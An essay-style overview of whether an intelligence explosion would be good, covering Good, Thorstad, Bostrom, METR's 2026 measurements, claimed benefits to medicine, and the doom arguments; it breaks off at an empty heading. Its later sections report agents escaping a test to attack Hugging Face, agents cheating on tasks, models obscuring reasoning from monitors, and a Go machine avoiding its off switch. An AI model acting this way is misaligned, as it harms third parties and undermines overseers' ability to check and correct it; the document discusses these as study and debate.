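# Whether an intelligence explosion would be desirable, and how powerful technology can be governed responsibly

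## What an intelligence explosion is and what it would mean for one to be good

An intelligence explosion is a fast, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Accounts usually begin around artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. They end with superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, science fiction writers and a few computer scientists. By 2026 at least one leading AI company had written a threshold for AI-accelerated progress into its safety policy. Whether such an explosion can happen and whether it would be good are separate disputes. The mathematician who first set out the idea took a position on both.

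### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

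Good's definition guarantees only the first round of improvement. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task must also be better at designing machines, but an explosion requires the gains to keep up in later rounds. If every round makes the machine 10 per cent more able, it is a thousand times as able after 73 rounds. If each round instead yields half the gain of the one before, starting with 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, the machine never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point. Good's argument is compatible with either series, and much of the later debate over feasibility is about whether the gains would keep up.

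Good also thought the machine necessary, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). A longer version of the passage on Bookmate, an e-book service, includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The passage gives a strong reason for haste but leaves a safety problem unsolved, with no estimate of how the two compare. Good seems to have changed his mind. According to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, he wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He had also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI, an online register of AI predictions, lists as incorrect.

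### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into wide use later. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) credits works by Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 with popularizing the idea. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, predicted that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He stressed that people cannot forecast what minds far beyond their own will do.

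In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three meanings of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the sense he took as central, which comes from Good, intelligent machines design even more intelligent machines. The strict sense comes from mathematics, where a quantity can go to infinity at a point, and it means that speed and intelligence would grow without limit.

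The loose sense is too wide for an ethical question, since it might include the Industrial Revolution. The strict sense requires infinite growth, which physics very probably rules out, and it is too narrow because a superintelligence could do immense good or harm with far less growth. From here on, "technological singularity" means an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, together with the break in human affairs that people expect it to bring.

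### Whether the growth would continue

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that advocates assume would follow. Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

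The best-known model is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Write I for the intelligence of the system. Its rate of growth equals the design effort that goes into it (Bostrom's "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of the next improvement ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, while difficulty stays constant, the rate of improvement, dI/dt, is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent finds the next step half as hard, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I goes to infinity in finite time. In Bostrom's version, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start after 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at month 18.

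The result depends on that falling difficulty. Bostrom inferred it from Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, by assuming that the effort behind the doublings had been roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort grew greatly. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because the industry added more labour and capital. Thorstad also criticises Chalmers, who held that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was the gap between Turing, whose designs led to the computer, and an average person, whose designs would have led to little. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

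Thorstad gives five general grounds for doubting that there will be an intelligence explosion. First, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Third, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest cannot, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster. Fourth, energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. Fifth, ability seems to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model in which extrapolated world population growth reached infinity in 2026.

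By late 2026 there was direct evidence bearing on these doubts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues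 (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time; public models now reach up to 27 hours. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due to AI. On 10 November the company announced in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold, basing this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's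 production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader of the laboratory, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Thorstad had invited believers to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The measure's weakness is the kind of task it covers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80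 per cent reliability the horizons implied by METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its real internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Ideas are also still getting harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accounts for this when interpreting the Anthropic result. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter about equally, she estimates that AI must speed up the researchers four- to ninefold to double the overall pace. After some months at that pace, the easy discoveries have been made and the required speedup is closer to tenfold, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra nonetheless thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. Thorstad's objection that the growth assumptions lack support was fair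 in 2024. It is now much weaker for the next few rounds of improvement, though it still applies to growth across many orders of magnitude.

### Five questions in one

"Would it be good?" runs together five questions: compared with what alternative, for whom, on what conditions, how soon, and decided by whom.

The alternative matters because nobody can choose a world without risk. Building superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of disaster looks reckless if nothing else would go wrong, but less reckless if disease and ageing would otherwise go on killing people as they do now, or if a less careful developer would build the same system two years later. Good made this kind of comparison in his remark about survival, which implies that humanity was in greater danger without the machine.

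Philosophers disagree more deeply about whom an intelligence explosion would have to be good for. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which here means people alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might ever live counts, whoever they turn out to be. Even among people alive now, the gains might go to very few. Thorstad notes that without intervention, a handful of technology companies could come to control most of the world economy, and human workers could lose the power to demand even subsistence wages.

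Most hopes for superintelligence assume that someone controls it. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, though the two may intend different things. Kurzweil's forecast of an end to ageing, hunger and pollution assumes that the machines work on humanity's behalf. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have the uncontrolled case in mind when they argue that superintelligence could bring existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If an explosion would be good when controlled and terrible otherwise, whether to start one depends on how likely control is.

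Whether an intelligence explosion would be good also depends on when it happens. An earlier superintelligence would bring any benefits to more of the people now alive, while a later one would leave more time for safety research and, as Thorstad points out, for rival projects to catch up and society to react. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) contrast his call with METR's finding. There may be little time to make such choices. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

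Finally, an outcome can be good even if nobody had the right to impose it. For now, the developers make most of the decisions and hold most of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged developers to regulate themselves on safety.

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Ruth and Daniel both believe that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it will cure ageing. Both believe that fifty more years of safety work would cut the risk to 1 per cent, but that half of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Ruth counts only people alive today. On average, each has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the cure if superintelligence is built now and about a 50 per cent chance if it is delayed, so she would build now. (Bostrom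 has calculated such trade-offs in terms of life expectancy.) Daniel counts everyone who might ever live, and he and Ruth both expect a thousand future people for each person alive today if humanity survives. Cutting the risk by nine percentage points would then save, on average, 90 future lives for every person alive today, so he would wait. Someone who accepts all these figures might still object to Ruth's plan because nobody has asked the other eight billion people whether they will take a 10 per cent chance of death.

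## The benefits expected from superintelligence

People who want superintelligence mostly want it for what it could do for health, wealth and safety. Their argument has four premises:

1. Disease, ageing, poverty and the other great dangers to humanity persist mainly because people lack knowledge.
2. Superintelligence would supply that knowledge far faster than people would.
3. The results would reach most people.
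4. No safer route would give nearly as much.

If all four are true, doing without superintelligence costs lives, although how much risk those lives would justify is a further question.

The heads of two AI companies wrote the best-known accounts of these benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI makes the more sweeping claims. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and predicts that both will become abundant in the 2030s. Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops in which AI speeds up AI research, the money it earns pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it uses. With abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, he writes, people could in theory have anything else. He gives few details about how any particular disease or shortage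 would end.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. That would end nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, cure most mental illness, and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years. This system is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. He thinks it would probably help build stronger systems, but that these would add less than one might imagine because gains in intelligence have diminishing returns.

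### Which problems come from a lack of knowledge

Alzheimer's disease fits the argument well. Nobody fully understands what causes it, so no amount of money or goodwill can produce a cure today. Poverty fits less well. Annual output per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and most of the technology behind the difference is widely known. Amodei points to corruption and weak institutions as obstacles, and he is less confident that AI can bring growth to poor countries than that it can invent medicines.

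He sees no strong reason, however, to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. This political strategy could fail no matter how much AI advances science.

### How much of biology can be compressed

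Amodei bases his forecast for medicine on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Small, poorly funded projects produced some of the best results. Since many discoveries do not depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

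Other steps are hard to speed up. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore predicts a tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical of a hundredfold one.

His forecasts for particular diseases are less rigorous than this reasoning. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, and he infers that most cancer would disappear within a century at the present pace. A century of such declines would cut the death rate by 87 per cent, and the 95 per cent reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and says that a second doubling would be "on trend". As he acknowledges, though, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving a two-year-old from measles can add seventy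 years to a life, but curing an eighty-year-old's cancer adds far fewer, because heart disease or dementia often follows. To raise life expectancy to 150, medicine would have to slow ageing itself. As evidence that this is possible, he cites some drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and some turtles that live for 200 years.

### What AI had discovered by late 2026

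In 2025, Altman expected systems capable of new insights to arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. In November, an Anthropic employee used the company's internal models to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

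The work was also cheap. On a single day in October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. It reports that 63 per cent of the papers solve their problem in full and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Of all the papers, 42 per cent have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

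This is strong evidence that AI can produce knowledge much faster than people can, at least when only a proof is needed, but weaker evidence of practical benefits. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas will be useful once mathematicians understand them.

Software offers a more immediate benefit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such proofs had been so laborious that a single one, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years. But software resembles mathematics in that a computer can check the answer at once.

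Biology is a harder test, and the year's best-known result is in dispute. In September Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

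The case fits Amodei's account of what AI can and cannot speed up, whoever deserves the credit. The agents searched existing data in less than a day, and a search of this kind might have revealed CRISPR's uses decades earlier. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do. Finding out requires laboratory work, and a useful treatment would then require trials.

### Clinical trials and institutions

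Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. Suppose that half of the patients with some disease die within two years. If researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, they need about 3,100 patients to show that a drug lowers the death rate to 45 per cent, but only about 35 to show that it lowers the rate to 10 per cent. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials. Regulators can also move quickly when they want to. Amodei notes that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough.

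But a better drug does not make its side effects easier to find. If a treatment kills one patient in a thousand, a trial with 35 people will almost certainly miss this side effect. To rule out a risk of that size with 95 per cent confidence, researchers must treat about 3,000 people without such a death. Doctors might accept the uncertainty in a drug for a deadly cancer, but hardly in a pill that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing. The benefit of such a pill would also take decades to observe directly. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements in the body that would show within months whether ageing had slowed. Researchers would still have to show that a drug that improves these biomarkers also lengthens life.

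Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of the technology will. They cite the prediction of a compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will simply overcome such obstacles. This is unfair to Amodei, who lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, complexity, human constraints and physical laws as limits on what intelligence can do, and expects AI to find ways around some of them only gradually. His actual disagreement with his critics is about how quickly institutions can change.

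In discussing clinical trials, Kapoor and colleagues also ask what stops computer simulation from replacing some tests, and how regulators could work differently. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Even AI tools that work can take a long time to benefit people. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in fields where errors are dangerous, adoption of AI lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

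### The economic gain so far

The economic figures for 2026 also show a long lag between what AI can do and the benefits it brings. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures measure extra spending, not whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman believes that a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". A few months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, reached a similar view. It found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all,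 and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes.

Furman is nonetheless an optimist by the standards of his profession. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026) reports that in July he predicted growth in output per hour would rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, and dismissed the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5 per cent, 28 years at 2.5 per cent and about seven years at 10 per cent.

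Productivity could still surge later. Furman guesses that only about a tenth of firms have learned to use AI profitably, and says the rest could gain a good deal even if the models stopped improving. The figures also describe AI well short of superintelligence. But they are evidence against expecting benefits within months of a gain in ability, since AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in the same year that economists struggled to find its effect on productivity.

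### Whether the benefits would reach most people

Medicine has a fairly good record of reaching poor countries. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and have nearly eradicated polio, and some inventions, such as single-dose vaccines, make distribution easier. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He says this would take a huge effort by governments, charities and companies.

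In his "dream scenario" for incomes, poor economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per head, about $13,000, in five to ten years. Starting from $2,000, output per head would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and population growth would lower both figures. Even in this scenario, then, catching up would take the full ten years, with growth at twice the rate that the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

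Altman wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated" in any person, company or country. He does not explain why a company or government that controlled such a system would share it. People could also lose their work, and with it their income or sense of purpose, even if they received the new medicines.

### Whether narrower AI could do the same

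Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, thinks humanity can have most of these benefits without superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and high capability. He would forbid systems that fully combine all three and permit what he calls Tool AI. This includes narrow systems with superhuman skill, such as programs that predict protein structures, and general systems that answer questions but do not act on their own. Developers could also combine limited components into a larger system that people can understand.

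In the chapter *Engineering the future* he sets two conditions for control. People must make the important decisions themselves, and any freedom a system has to act must come with a guarantee that includes a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For the most demanding cases he hopes for mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove such things about short programs, and judging by the 123 software libraries, AI seems to be making this easier. Proving how a large AI model will behave is much harder.

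Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer under his approach. He argues that cures would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or social collapse, and that if AGI turns out to offer something unique, humanity can build it once it is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That may be true of humanity over the centuries, but people who die during the wait would not benefit.

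The main reply is Amodei's argument that AI will transform biology by doing nearly everything biologists do, from choosing the question to directing the laboratory, and that a tool for analysing data would achieve far less. For example, recognising that a bacterial defence could edit human genes required connecting two distant subjects, and a narrow system would not be designed to look for such a connection. The 2026 results give this argument some support, because Claude is a general-purpose model that works with considerable autonomy. But if Mestre is right that people guided the enzyme search, it was closer to the kind of work that Aguirre would permit.

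How much medical progress the safer route would sacrifice depends on what limits the pace of biology. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were already reporting that they were two or three times as productive as before. If tools tripled the pace of biology as a whole, a century's progress would take about 33 years, compared with ten at Amodei's tenfold pace. But if trials and experiments limited biology to four times its present pace, however intelligent the researchers, the same progress would take 25 years even with superintelligence, only eight years less than with tools. Amodei's own assumption about diminishing returns also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. If he is right, AI at about the level of the best human scientists would provide most of the medical benefit, and developers could stop there without losing much.

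## The argument that superintelligence would end in catastrophe

Stopping at the level of the best human scientists would also reduce the danger that critics of superintelligence fear most: that people would lose control of it and never get it back. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a compact version of their argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025):

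1. It is possible to build a machine that is vastly better than people at whatever it takes to gain power over the world.
2. Such a machine could exist fairly soon.
3. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

The argument also depends on people being unable to correct the failure afterwards, a premise its advocates often leave unstated. Airlines and drug companies make deadly mistakes too, but people survive to learn from them.

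If all four premises hold, building such machines without solving alignment puts humanity at risk. The size of the risk depends on how likely each step is, given the ones before it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 41 per cent, but at 50 per cent each it falls to 6 per cent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach estimates of the risk that differ almost sevenfold.

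### Whether such machines are possible, and how soon

Häggström infers that such a machine is possible because he assumes that evolution did not bring people near the highest attainable intelligence and that thinking is information processing, which silicon can do as well as brain cells. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. It also adds that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days.

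Power over the world takes more than skill at thinking, however, and an AI has no body. Häggström replies that AI agents already act on the internet, and that an AI could persuade people to do its physical work. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei likewise points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. A better objection is that slow experiments and missing data would hinder a quick conquest, just as they hinder quick cures. But this would only give people more time, which helps if they notice the danger and use the time well.

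Forecasters disagree widely about when such machines might arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 2047 as their median date for AI that outdoes top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, assuming it comes this century. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027. A late arrival would leave more time to solve alignment but would not make an unaligned superintelligence safer.

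### Why a machine might have the wrong goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A small-scale example is a chess program that searches for the moves with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program searches just as skilfully for the quickest way to lose. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The thesis implies that intelligence alone would not prevent such a goal, not that such a goal is likely.

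According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most goals give a machine reasons to seek the same few things, such as survival and resources. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go, for example, cannot win if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It could also use money to bribe its opponent. People may be obstacles to the machine or useful to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's observation that human beings consist of "conveniently located atoms" and depend on many other local resources.

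Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that this argument attributes human drives to machines. He says evolution gave people the wish to survive and dominate because they are social animals that compete with one another, and that engineers have no reason to build such wishes into AI. That is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to hate people or crave power. But the Go machine could avoid the off switch without fearing death, because it only has to predict that being switched off would make it lose.

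LeCun's view fits systems that answer a question and stop, since they have little use for survival or money. But the argument for catastrophe is about machines that plan far ahead to achieve a goal. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely plan this way, and developers are already building agents to carry out longer and longer tasks.

### Whether greater reason brings better morals

Immanuel Kant held that reason by itself tells every rational being what is right. If so, a superintelligence might understand morality better than people do and act accordingly. In a related argument, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed in 2021 that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outwit humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental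 intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal, see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and choose a better one.

Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He agrees that the paperclip machine could think about ethics, but argues that its only standard for judging another goal against its own is the number of paperclips. By that standard, a switch to protecting ecosystems almost always looks like a mistake. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across, but offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changes its goal. The machine would then accept.

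He admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. But morality would save humanity only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. The last claim is hard to believe, since people often do what they know to be wrong. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. If the right thing to do were to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

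### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Häggström assumes that an unaligned AI *may* put its own goals first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). MIRI itself states that with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". If that is right, it hardly matters who builds the AI, because a careful company would fail just as a reckless one would. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to halt the work by treaty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one.

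Their reason is that nobody writes an AI's goals into it. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar kept them alive. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. In the same way, an AI might acquire a goal that merely coincided with pleasing its trainers and, once it had the power, pursue that goal in ways that leave no room for people.

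However, developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution could not inspect or correct anyone's goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book only partly explains some of its premises. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

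Amodei objects to the whole method because he thinks arguments from first principles predict AI behaviour badly. As he describes the pessimists' reasoning, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general. In his experience, such neat accounts of what a model will learn are often wrong. This one assumes that the model pursues only one goal, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from. Later training seems mainly to select among these.

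Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extinction for the way they treat animals. Training often produces strange behaviour, and he expects some of it to be persistent and some to be destructive, which he thinks is enough to make very capable systems dangerous. He therefore accepts that an AI may turn against people, but denies that this is inevitable or that theory shows it to be probable. His evidence comes from models well short of superintelligence, though, and he notes that models behave more coherently as they take on longer tasks. The description of AI as single-minded may therefore fit future systems better than present ones.

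An incident in July 2026 gave some support to both sides. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agents used harmful means to pursue an ordinary goal. Yet they do not seem to have wanted power for its own sake, and people recovered from the attack.

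In December the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. The rates ranged from less than 1% of runs to more than half, and the model that cheated least was among the most capable. Bad behaviour evidently does not have to increase with ability, and developers can do a lot to reduce it. But even a model that cheats in 1% of runs would cheat 10,000 times in a million.

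### Whether people could recover from a failure

LeCun also thinks that people will be able to deal with dangerous AI as it develops. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from a popular podcast into their premises, and compared LeCun's arguments with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

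LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. He says that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replies that people can repair the damage from a computer crime but cannot recover from extinction. He says that to guarantee safety, developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of errors for a century or more, even while it changes itself.

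Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that no technology could provide, and a very low risk might be good enough. LeCun's comparison with spam filters has a more serious flaw, because a filter can miss some messages without ruining the user, but a single missed attack by a superintelligent AI could be catastrophic. The defending AIs would also have to be trustworthy, and they might share the attackers' faults if developers train both by the same methods.

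Recovery is easiest when developers catch a problem before they release a model, but Häggström doubts that their tests can ensure this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that can deceive its testers could hide that ability from them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the leading models were becoming harder to oversee because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Monitors therefore learn less from reading that reasoning as the models become more capable.

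### What experts estimate

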